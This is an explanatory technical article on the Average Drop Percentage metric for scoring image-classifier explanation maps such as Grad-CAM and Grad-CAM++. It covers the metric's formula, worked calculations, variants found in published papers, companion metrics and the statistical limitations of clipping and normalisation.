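# The Average Drop Percentage metric for explanation maps: definition, interpretation and limitations

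## What an explanation map is and why it needs a test

Average Drop Percentage (Average Drop) measures how well a heat map accounts for an image classifier's decision. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues introduced the metric in *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a paper on a new way of drawing such heat maps, and it is still widely used. The heat map is also called an explanation map, saliency map or attribution map. It has one weight per pixel, usually between 0 and 1, and a high weight is meant to mark a pixel that mattered for the decision.

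### From image to confidence

A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs one number for each class. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, whose layers slide small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, while filters in late layers respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. The feature maps shrink through the network, so for an input of 224 × 224 pixels, a map in the last convolutional layer often has only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells.

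From these late feature maps the network computes a raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any number, including a negative one, and means little alone. A function with the name softmax turns the logits into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(j))

Here S(c) is the logit, or raw score, of class c, and the sum runs over all classes j, so the confidence in one class depends on all the logits. For example, logits of 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "rabbit" give confidences of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the logit for "cat" rises to 4 and the other two stay the same, the confidence in "dog" falls to about 49%.

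High confidence also does not guarantee that a network is right. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, changed a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice. A standard network then classified it as "airliner" with more than 99.99% confidence.

### Building a class activation map

People most often use Average Drop to score explanation maps called class activation maps, or CAMs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues described the first of them in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), for networks with very simple final layers. After the last convolutional layer, such a network pools each feature map over all its positions, leaving one number per feature map. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights learned in training. A feature map that responds to floppy ears might have a large weight for "spaniel"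 and a negative one for "tiger cat".

Because all of this is addition, the order does not matter. One can first take the weighted sum of the feature maps at each position,

M(x, y) = Σ w(k) · A(k, x, y),

where A(k, x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y) and w(k) is its weight for the class, and only then add up the positions. The total is the same logit. M(x, y) is therefore the share of the logit that came from that position, and the grid of these shares is the class activation map. (Zhou and colleagues set the network's constant bias term to zero, so nothing is left over.)

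For example, a network might have two feature maps on a grid of four positions. One responds to dog ears, has the values 4, 2, 0 and 0, and carries a weight of 0.5 for "dog". The other responds to whiskers, has the values 0, 2, 0 and 4, and carries a weight of −0.25. The weighted sums at the four positions are 2, 0.5, 0 and −1. They add up to 1.5, which is the logit for "dog".

Later methods apply a few more steps to the grid before displaying it. They set negative values to zero, which in the toy case leaves 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Selvaraju and colleagues do this because they want only the places that raise the class score, and places with negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture. They found that without this step the map sometimes spread beyond the object. After this step, the values no longer add up to the logit. In the example, they sum to 2.5, while the logit is 1.5.

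The method then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, interpolating smoothly between cells. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, so these maps look like soft blobs and cannot follow the outline of anything small.

The last step rescales the values to the range from 0 to 1, commonly by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest. The toy map becomes 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. After this step, the brightest point of every map is exactly 1, however weak the evidence behind it. *Score-CAM*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, shows a picture in which the network has 49.6% confidence in "bull mastiff" and 0.2% in "tiger cat", yet each animal gets a clear map. Rescaling helps the viewer find the cat, but the map's brightness doesn't indicate how strong the network's evidence for it was.

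### Three ways of choosing the weights

The original method works only for networks with the simple ending. To use it on other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers and retrain the networks, which typically lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. Three later methods keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, uses gradients to weight each feature map. For every position in the map, it computes how much the logit would change if the value there rose slightly, then averages these results to get the map's weight. It needs no retraining, and for a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, it gives the same explanation map as the original CAM method.

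Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted one and counts only positive gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced it because the plain average gives a small weight to a pattern that covers a small area, so one of two dogs in a picture can fade from the map.

Score-CAM does not use gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the image, runs the network on the masked image, and derives the map's weight from the resulting class score. Wang and colleagues argue that gradients can mislead. In their example, the feature map with the largest gradient-based weight raised the class score least when they gave the network only the region that map highlights.

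So different methods can produce different maps for the same network and photograph, and the methods provide no way to tell which map comes closest to what the network did.

### Why looking at the maps does not settle it

Choosing a map by eye is natural but has two problems, even when the map sits neatly on the dog and looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog".

One reason to test explanation maps is that a picture can look like an explanation without having anything to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. The edge detector has no access to the network or its training data, yet its pictures are strikingly similar to some of the maps. The paper also compares maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one with random weights. The maps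 that most resembled edges, those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, barely changed, which suggests that their visual appeal comes largely from the outlines in the photograph.

The other problem is that viewers may judge a map by what they expect it to show. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a classifier is trained to detect tumours in X-rays, and every training image with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to look for the cross because that is the easiest way to get the right answer, a strategy usually called a shortcut. An explanation map that highlights the cross and not the tissue will look wrong to a doctor, even though it accurately shows what the bad classifier is doing. A map that highlighted the tumour would look far better but would misrepresent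 how the classifier reached its answer.

Real classifiers come close to this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied chest X-rays from several hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health, so a program given only an image's source could rank patients by risk fairly well. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two. Its activation maps were bright on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

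In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that explanation maps for COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the positive and negative images. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and the classifier's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is much better evidence than the heat map alone, because it shows how the classifier's output changes when the suspected cause changes.

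The problem also occurs in newer designs such as the vision transformer, whose architecture differs from that of convolutional networks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a component that attends to text in the corner of chest X-rays, across two datasets and three versions of the vision transformer.

### Faithfulness, localisation and trust

A good deal of confusion about explanation maps comes from running together three aims that call for different tests.

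Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language models, contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The map on the cross, for example, is faithful but implausible. The paper argues that treating the two as the same is dangerous. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case.

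Localisation is a map's ability to find the object. Localisation tests compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn, checking whether the brightest point falls inside it or how much the two areas overlap. These tests are sensible if the map is to serve as an object detector. As tests of explanation, they assume that the classifier used the object, which is what is in doubt. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) distinguishes localisation from explanation in a study of tumour images. Its classifiers were accurate while their Grad-CAM maps matched the annotated tumours poorly, and the researchers point out that this mismatch does not establish whether the classifiers used something outside the tumour.

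Researchers measure trust by asking the people who see the map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated their agreement with the statement that, given the explanation, they trusted the model's classification. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed maps for 250 images to 13 people with no knowledge of the field. Grad-CAM++ received about 110 points, Grad-CAM 56, and "same" the remaining 84. But the participants were asked which map best described the object, and the images came from five classes on which the network did especially well. The result shows that people liked the maps, but the study didn't test whether the maps would lower their trust in a network that was right for the wrong reason, as a good map should.

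Average Drop is a faithfulness metric. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed it because human ratings and overlap with hand-drawn boxes may not reflect the actual factors behind a network's decision.

### Masking the image and running the model again

Faithfulness is hard to test directly because nobody knows which pixels of an ordinary photograph the network relied on. Researchers can instead change the image and observe how the output changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with their markers.

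Occlusion, an older version of the idea, covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the score for the class changes. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM against occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation with the occlusion results was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means the same ordering. Neither figure is high. Occlusion is slow because every patch needs its own run of the network.

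Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the explanation map itself to cover the image, so each map needs only one extra run of the network. They multiply the image by the map, pixel by pixel. A pixel with weight 1 stays the same, one with weight 0.5 keeps half its value, and one with weight 0 becomes zero. Confusingly, they call the product an "explanation map"; a clearer name is the masked image. The network then classifies the masked image. Its confidence in the class is the masked score O, which can be compared with the original score Y for the whole image. Average Drop is the loss of confidence from Y to O as a percentage of Y, averaged over many images, with any gain counted as zero.

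For the X-ray classifier with the cross, this reverses how a person would rank the two maps by eye. Masking the image with the map that highlights the cross leaves little but the cross, so the classifier's confidence in "tumour" should hold, as long as it treats the darkened image much as it treats a normal one. Masking the image with the better-looking map, which highlights the tumour, removes the cross, so confidence should fall.

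## The formula, a worked calculation and the first results

### The formula and the procedure

For a set of N images,

Average Drop = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, Y(i) − O(i)) / Y(i)

The sum runs over the images, from i = 1 to i = N, and Y(i) and O(i) are the original and masked scores for image i. The expression max(0, ...) replaces a negative loss, which is a gain, with zero. Dividing by Y(i) turns the loss into a fraction of what the network started with. (The next section gives the reasons for the zero and the division.)

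The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the network on the whole image, choose a class and record the confidence Y. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the class that the network itself predicts.
2. Draw the explanation map for that class, enlarge it to the size of the image and rescale it to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by the map, pixel by pixel.
4. Run the same network on the masked image and record its confidence O in the class from step 1, even if another class now comes out on top.
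5. Subtract O from Y, replace a negative result with zero, divide by Y and multiply by 100.
6. Do this for every image and take the mean.

Because of step 4, a small drop does not guarantee that the network gives the same answer. Suppose its confidence in "dog" falls from 0.40 to 0.38 while its confidence in "cat" rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The drop is 5%, but the answer changes to "cat". If confidence in "dog" instead falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the drop is 42% and the answer is still "dog".

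In the original Grad-CAM++ paper, the formula for the masked image omits the rescaling in step 2, which the paper introduces as a modification for a separate test of localisation. Domeniconi and colleagues state the rescaling explicitly and apply it before computing any metric. The Grad-CAM++ paper also uses the letter Y in two ways. In the derivation of the feature-map weights, Y can stand for the exponential of the logit, while in the metric it stands for the network's confidence.

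Chattopadhyay and colleagues also mistakenly print the sum without dividing it by N. Their text says that they compute the value for each image and average it over the dataset, and their results only make sense that way. They report an Average Drop of 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With that average, the undivided sum would be about 1.8 million. Wang and colleagues copied the undivided sum into the Score-CAM paper, although they divide by N in the formula for Average Increase beside it.

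Two papers give cleaner versions of the formula. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) defines the drop for one image and describes the averaging over a set in words. *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (Venturelli, Costa and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole formula, including the division.

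### Five images worked through

The table applies the formula to five invented images.

| Image | Original score Y | Masked score O | Loss Y − O | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

The first row is the example from a footnote by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. The network loses half of its confidence, so the drop is 50%. In the third row the network is more confident with the masked image than with the whole one, so the drop counts as zero. The five drops add up to 145.3%, and dividing by five gives an Average Drop of 29.1%.

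The order of operations matters. Adding up all the losses first (0.72, with the gain again counted as zero) and then dividing by the sum of the original scores (3.15) would give 22.9%. The difference comes mainly from image 4, which lost less confidence than image 1 in absolute terms but lost nearly all of its original score. Its percentage drop makes up about 62% of the total used to calculate the average.

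A mean can also hide a large drop in one class. Venturelli and colleagues tested a network with 16 feature maps in its last convolutional block and reported the Average Drop for each of ten classes. Grad-CAM's mean over the classes was 9.25%, but its Average Drop was 0.08% for trucks and 47.7% for dogs. Without dogs, the mean would be about 5%. The figure for dogs would be more useful than the mean to anyone who wanted to use Grad-CAM on that network.

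### Average Increase and Win %

Chattopadhyay and colleagues defined two companion metrics. One is the percentage of images whose masked score is higher than their original score, which they call "% Increase in Confidence" and later papers usually call Average Increase. Higher is better. They expected some images to score higher when masked because an object's surroundings can distract the network. In the table, only image 3 scores higher, so the Average Increase is 20%. Image 5 does not count because its score stayed the same.

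The name is misleading because the metric does not average any increases. It counts the images for which confidence rose, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.601 adds as much as a rise from 0.60 to 0.75. Average Drop does measure how far confidence fell, but it counts every rise as zero.

A better Average Drop does not always come with a better Average Increase. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), which introduces a method that combines several kinds of map, reports an Average Drop of 13.25% and an Average Increase of 42.25% on ImageNet. On a set of plant disease images, the drop was better, at 6.17%, but the increase was much worse, at 12.80%. One possible reason is that a network already 99% confident in an image can gain at most one percentage point, so increases become rare when most of the images are like that.

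The other companion metric, Win %, compares two methods image by image. It is the percentage of images on which one method's map causes a smaller fall in confidence than the other's. It doesn't measure the size of the difference, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which two methods were compared. *SS-CAM* (2020), for example, reports Win % scores of 49.8% and 47.8% for two versions of its method against Score-CAM, which means that both versions roughly tied with Score-CAM. These scores aren't directly comparable to the 70.72% that Grad-CAM++ achieved on ImageNet, because Grad-CAM++ was compared with Grad-CAM.

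### The original experiments

The Grad-CAM++ paper appeared as a preprint in October 2017 and at the IEEE/CVF Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision in 2018. The conference version's title has "Generalized Gradient-Based" in place of "Improved". The main experiments compare Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on VGG-16, a convolutional network that was already standard. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose an off-the-shelf copy because earlier work had used the same model.

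The comparison used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Pascal VOC 2007, which has 20 classes and pictures that often contain several objects. For the VOC comparison, the network was first trained further on VOC images.

| Dataset and metric | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: Average Drop (lower is better) | 36.84% | 46.56% |
| ImageNet: Average Increase (higher is better) | 17.05% | 13.42% |
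| ImageNet: Win % (higher is better) | 70.72% | 29.28% |
| VOC 2007: Average Drop (lower is better) | 19.53% | 28.54% |
| VOC 2007: Average Increase (higher is better) | 18.96% | 21.43% |
| VOC 2007: Win % (higher is better) | 61.47% | 39.44% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ scored better than Grad-CAM on all three metrics. With Grad-CAM++ maps as masks, the network kept on average about 63% of its original confidence (counting gains as no change), compared with about 53% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's map still did better on nearly three images in ten. A better average is a reason to prefer one method across many images, but users cannot infer from it which of two maps to trust for a particular photograph.

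The VOC results are mixed. Grad-CAM++ again had the lower Average Drop and won on more images, but Grad-CAM had the better Average Increase, 21.43% against 18.96%, a gap of about 62 of the 2,510 validation images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless write that the table "once again supports the superior performance of Grad-CAM++". That is a fair reading of the first two measures, but it leaves out Average Increase. Grad-CAM also had the better Average Increase in the paper's appendix, which repeats the VOC test with ResNet-50 instead of VGG-16.

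A small example shows how such a split can arise. Suppose method A loses 10% of the confidence on each of five images, while method B raises the confidence on two images and loses 30% on the other three. A has the lower Average Drop, 10% against 18%, and wins on three of the five images, but its Average Increase is 0%, against 40% for B. Which method is better depends on whether one prefers small losses on every image or gains on some images and larger losses on the rest.

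(The two Win % scores for VOC add up to 100.91%. The excess corresponds to about 23 images, which would fit if the paper counted ties as wins for both methods. A misprint is also possible.)

Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM differed most on video. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested 3,000 clips from Sports-1M, a collection of sports videos, using C3D, a network whose filters slide through time as well as across the picture. Average Drop was 59.79% for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's maps left the network with less than 5% of its confidence on average. This is strong evidence that the network could not recognise the sport from what those maps preserved, but weaker evidence that the maps highlighted the wrong places, because a map in the right place can also be too dim or too small to leave a usable picture.

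The same doubt applies to the photographs, and another experiment in the paper partly supports it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used VOC 2012 images to measure how well each method's map overlapped with boxes drawn around the objects. When they kept every pixel with a weight above zero, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.34 and Grad-CAM scored 0.33. When they kept only pixels with a weight above 0.25, the scores were 0.38 and 0.28, and above 0.5 they were 0.28 and 0.16. They take this as support for their view that Grad-CAM's maps generally have lower intensity on the objects.

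That matters for Average Drop because the metric multiplies the image by those intensities. A brighter map leaves a brighter picture, which may well preserve more confidence even if both maps mark the same region. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude from the lower drop that Grad-CAM++ includes more of what is relevant to the decision, whether object or context. The results are compatible with that, but the lower drop could also come from greater brightness rather than better placement.

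The order of the two methods has also varied in later work. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on a network for plant diseases, reported a drop of 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++.

### The separate test with people

The trust study scored the methods by the answers of 13 people, not by Average Drop. Each image was worth one point, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues divided in proportion to the answers. If five people chose the Grad-CAM++ map, four chose the Grad-CAM map and four answered "same", Grad-CAM++ received 0.38 points, Grad-CAM received 0.31 and "same" received 0.31.

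Over all the images, about a third of the answers expressed no preference. Of the rest, 66% favored Grad-CAM++, which is close to its Win % of 70.72% on ImageNet. The closeness of these figures doesn't mean that the two tests confirm each other, because they measured different things on different sets of images. People judged how well a map described the object, and only in five classes, while Win % covers the whole validation set and counts even a minute difference in confidence as a win. Similar totals also don't show that people preferred the particular maps that preserved more confidence. Testing that would require comparing the two results image by image.

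### Formulas that differ in print

Anyone who takes the formula from a later paper should check it first, because the printed versions do not all measure the same thing. The most consequential difference is in the paper from the University of Bologna (May 2026) by Domeniconi and colleagues. As printed, its formula for one image divides by the masked score:

max(0, Y − O) / O

With the printed variant, a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 is a drop of 100%, where the original formula gives 50%. A fall from 0.30 to 0.03 becomes 900%, and the average for the five images in the table rises from 29.1% to 201.1%. The original formula cannot exceed 100%, because confidence cannot fall below zero, but the printed variant has no upper limit. It divides by the masked score, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

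If d is the ordinary drop as a fraction, the variant equals d / (1 − d), which rises whenever d rises, so both formulas rank two maps for a single image in the same order. Averages over several images can rank two methods differently. Suppose one method has drops of 50% and 50%, and another has drops of 0% and 90%. The ordinary averages are 50% and 45%, so the second method scores better. The variant's averages are 100% and 450%, so the first method scores better.

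This is probably a misprint. Elsewhere in the paper, Domeniconi and colleagues use 1 − Average Drop as one part of a combined score, which works only if Average Drop stays between 0 and 1. For the image whose confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.03, the printed formula would make that part −8. Their code is public, so readers can check which version they ran.

Other papers appear to change the calculation on purpose. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) uses a "confidence drop" that goes below zero when the masked image raises the score, so it seems not to replace gains with zero. On the five images, the gain in the third row would then count as −25%, and the average would be 24.1%.

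*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) uses the same formula for the drop but changes the mask to keep only the 15% of pixels with the highest weights. *TAME* (2023) also keeps only a chosen percentage of the pixels, to test whether the map ranks them well, and notes that a smaller percentage makes the test much harder. Neither paper's scores are comparable with those from the original procedure, in which every pixel with a weight above zero contributes to the masked image.

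The formula for Average Increase can also be misread. *Integrated Grad-CAM* prints it as an average of sign(O − Y), where O and Y are again the masked and original scores. Under the standard sign function, which gives 1 for a positive number, 0 for zero and −1 for a negative number, the five images would have an Average Increase of −40%. *TAME* and *Fusion-CAM* also write "sign", but define it as 1 if the score rose and 0 otherwise, which gives the intended 20%.

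*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of networks that analyse faces, reports an "Average Drop %" for which higher is better, whereas lower is better in the test of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. It uses negative maps as masks, which darken the parts of the face that the explanation marks as important, so the network's confidence should fall.

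## Why the drop is clipped at zero and divided by the original score

The formula for one image, max(0, Y − O) / Y, clips the drop at zero and divides it by the original score. A simpler metric could omit both steps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they use max to handle cases where O is greater than Y. For the division, they give only an example, in which a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. The two steps are connected, because the division creates most of the need for the clip.

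### Why a relative change needs a floor

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the difference Y − O lies between −1 and 1, and rises and falls have the same limit. Dividing by Y removes that symmetry. The score can fall by at most Y, so a drop cannot exceed 100%. But a rise from Y to 1 is a relative change of (1 − Y) / Y, which grows without limit as Y approaches zero.

If rises count as negative drops, an image whose score goes from 0.01 to 0.90 has a drop of −8,900%. Suppose the other 99 images in a test set of 100 each have a drop of 30%. The unclipped average is then −59.3%, which could be read as masking having made the network more confident, even though it lowered the scores of 99 of the 100 images. In a set of 1,000 images, the same outlier would still pull the average from 30% down to 21.1%. With clipping, the outlier counts as zero, and the average for the 100 images is 29.7%.

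How large a rise can be depends on which class the evaluator scores. If the evaluator scores the class the network predicted, Y cannot be lower than 1 divided by the number of classes. With two classes, Y is at least 0.5, so a rise, like a drop, cannot exceed 100%. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the minimum is 0.001, which allows a rise of 99,900%. A network's top score is rarely that low, but its score for another class often is, so very large rises are more likely when evaluators score the correct label even for images the network got wrong.

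A table in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) shows how averages of relative changes can mislead. It compares four CAM methods with a modified version of each and reports the relative change in Average Increase. On ultrasound images, Average Increase rose by 117.95% for one method, stayed the same for another, and fell by 61.54% and 12.90% for the other two. The table's average is a 10.88% rise, although only one of the four methods improved.

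### What the clip costs

Clipping counts every rise in confidence as zero, so rises cannot offset drops in the average. In the five-image example, this increased the Average Drop from 24.1% to 29.1%. Because clipping discards the size of the rises, two quite different methods can get the same score. Suppose both methods lose 10% of the original confidence on half of the images. On the other half, one method leaves the confidence unchanged, while the other raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Both have an Average Drop of 5%.

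Clipping also prevents random changes in the score from cancelling out. Masking disturbs a network in ways that have little to do with the quality of the map, raising some scores and lowering others. These changes would largely cancel in an ordinary average, but clipping counts every rise as a drop of zero, so only the falls add to the result.

The effect is easy to calculate if the relative changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Half of the images rise and count as zero. On the other half, the falls average s · √(2/π), or about 0.8s. The mean over all images is half of that:

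Expected Average Drop = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s

With s = 10%, the Average Drop is about 4%, even though masking doesn't change average confidence. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 4%.

If the mean change is a drop of m instead of zero, the expected value becomes m · Φ(m/s) + s · φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. The table gives some values.

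| Mean change before clipping | Standard deviation | Expected Average Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 5% drop | 10% | 7.0% |
| 5% drop | 30% | 14.6% |
| 40% drop | 10% | 40.0% |

The two methods with a mean drop of 5% lower confidence by the same amount on average, but the less consistent one gets an Average Drop about twice as high. This penalty for inconsistency may suit someone who needs a map to work on every image, but it is hidden in a number that looks like a plain average. In the last row, the clip makes almost no difference because confidence rises on hardly any images. The distortion is therefore greatest at low scores, where researchers compare the best methods.

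The figures are only a guide, because a drop cannot exceed 100% and so real changes cannot be exactly normally distributed. Whenever some scores rise, the clipped average is higher than the unclipped one, whatever the distribution.

### From counting rises to measuring them

Chattopadhyay and colleagues published Average Drop alongside Average Increase, which recovers part of the information that clipping discards. Researchers still report the two together, as *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) does for a new method, ADAPT-CAM.

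Average Increase ignores the size of a rise, so it is easy to score well on. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* includes a dummy method called Fake-CAM, whose map leaves almost the whole image visible and explains nothing. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Increase of 45.51%, while the best real method, Score-CAM, had 24.75%. On ResNet-50 the two figures were 47.54% and 46.00%. A result slightly below 50% is about what one would expect from a mask that changes almost nothing, because the confidence moves by a tiny amount, upwards nearly as often as downwards, and each rise counts in full.

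Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, responded with a metric that measures how large the rises are. Their abstract claims to "fix a fundamental flaw in two of the most common evaluation metrics" without naming the flaw or the metrics. The poster by Zhang and colleagues is more specific: the metrics are Average Drop and Average Increase, and Fake-CAM is a trivial solution to both. They propose to report a third number with them, Average Gain. Its usual formula is

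Average Gain = (100 / N) · Σ max(0, O(i) − Y(i)) / (1 − Y(i))

A higher Average Gain is better. The denominator, 1 − Y, is the largest possible rise in confidence. In the five-image example, only one image gains confidence, from 0.60 to 0.75. That rise is 37.5% of the possible 0.40, so the Average Gain over the five images is 7.5%. If its confidence had risen only to 0.601, the Average Gain would be 0.05%, but the Average Increase would be the same.

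Average Gain divides by 1 − Y, which is the network's combined confidence in all the other classes, since all confidences add up to 1. Average Gain is therefore the Average Drop formula applied to those classes together. It has the same limit of 100%, so a jump from 0.01 to 0.90 counts as 89.9% and can't dominate an average.

The table shows some of the results that Zhang and colleagues obtained on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

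| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Average Gain (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8% | 46.0% | 1.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2% | 44.4% | 17.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.9% | 42.1% | 16.0% |
| Score-CAM | 8.6% | 56.7% | 26.6% |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5% | 92.8% | 68.8% |

Fake-CAM beats Grad-CAM on the two older metrics, but its Average Gain is less than a tenth of Grad-CAM's. Calling Average Gain a "fix" is still a little generous, because Average Drop itself has not changed and Fake-CAM still has the best value on it. Opti-CAM's own figures need caution, because the method optimizes its map to raise the class score of the masked image.

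Average Gain also separates the dummy method, Fake-CAM, from the real methods much less well on vision transformers. On ViT-B, Average Gain was 0.4% for Fake-CAM, 2.5% for Grad-CAM and only 0.2% for Layer-CAM, another real method. Layer-CAM's maps removed most of the network's confidence, with an Average Drop of 82.0%, whereas Fake-CAM's maps barely affected it. Because Average Gain is close to zero in both cases, it only makes sense alongside Average Drop, which distinguishes them.

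There is some doubt about which denominator Zhang and colleagues used. Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, give the formula with 1 − Y as the denominator, which they call the "room for improvement", and credit the formula to Opti-CAM. Xplique's *Average Gain*, a documentation page for a software library, describes the same division. But Sicre (2023), an Opti-CAM co-author, divides by Y in the slides *Visual interpretability*. Dividing by Y makes the rise from 0.60 to 0.75 count as 25% and again leaves rises without an upper limit.

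The slides also leave out the division by N for both Average Drop and Average Gain, so Y may be a slip. However, one of the published results is hard to reconcile with 1 − Y. For Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B, the poster gives an Average Increase of 1.0% and an Average Gain of 1.5%. With 1 − Y as the denominator, no image can contribute more than 100%, so the average gain cannot be higher than the percentage of images whose score rose. Dividing by Y would make the two figures possible, but a misprint could also explain them. Anyone comparing a new method with these results should check the code first.

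The version with 1 − Y magnifies small changes when the network is nearly certain. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9995 counts as a gain of 50%, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 10%. If the computer rounds Y to exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. Because the denominators differ, subtracting Average Drop from Average Gain does not give the net change. At an original score of 0.8, losing 0.1 is a drop of 12.5%, but gaining 0.1 is a gain of 50%.

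### What dividing by the original score changes

Dividing by Y makes a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 count the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. The argument for this is that an image with a low original score would otherwise hardly affect the average, however bad its map was. If Y is 0.02, the score cannot fall by more than 0.02, even if masking removes everything the network relied on.

Dividing by the original score Y makes a fall from 2% to 1% count as a 50% drop, even though it may not mean much. The class score was already very low, and at that level small disturbances have a large effect on the metric. If the masked score is off by 0.01, the drop changes by about 1 percentage point when Y is 0.9, by 10 points when Y is 0.1 and by 50 points when Y is 0.02.

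An alternative, the pooled ratio, divides the sum of the losses by the sum of the original scores. It is also an average of the percentage drops, but it weights each image by its original score, so an image that starts at 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that starts at 0.1. In the five-image example, pooling lowered the result from 29.1% to 22.9%.

The choice can change which of two methods ranks better, even though both start from the same original scores. In this example, each method lowers the score on only one of two images.

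| | Image with Y = 0.9 | Image with Y = 0.1 | Average Drop | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | falls to 0.6 | stays at 0.1 | 16.7% | 30% |
| Method B | stays at 0.9 | falls to 0.05 | 25% | 5% |

Method A is better by Average Drop and much worse by the pooled ratio. Average Drop is the natural choice for measuring what share of its confidence the network loses on a typical image. The pooled ratio measures the share of total confidence lost across the whole test set, and it is less sensitive to noise in images that the network was unsure about.

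Many evaluators also reduce the influence of low scores by choosing which images to test. Couairon and colleagues, for instance, used 2,000 ImageNet images that their network had classified correctly. This removes many images with a low Y, but it raises the share of very confident predictions, for which the formula has the opposite problem.

### Why confident images show small drops

Softmax flattens out as confidence approaches 1, so a large change in the logits makes little difference to the output. This is called saturation. With only two classes, the confidence depends on the difference z between their logits:

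Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The table shows what happens when masking lowers z by exactly 1, starting from different levels of confidence.

| Original score Y | Masked score O | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.17% |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.768 | 14.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.462 | 34.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 46.2% |

The loss of evidence is the same in every row, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly half. Halving a confidence of 0.99 requires a fall of about 4.6 in z, whereas halving a confidence of 0.50 requires a fall of only 1.1.

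The same thing happens with any number of classes. If masking lowers the logit of the class by d and leaves the other logits alone, the drop is

(1 − Y)(exp(d) − 1) / (Y + (1 − Y) · exp(d))

For small d, the relative drop (Y − O)/Y is roughly (1 − Y) · d, while the plain difference Y − O is roughly Y(1 − Y) · d. Dividing by Y therefore removes the factor Y but leaves the factor 1 − Y, which is close to zero for images the model classifies with high confidence.

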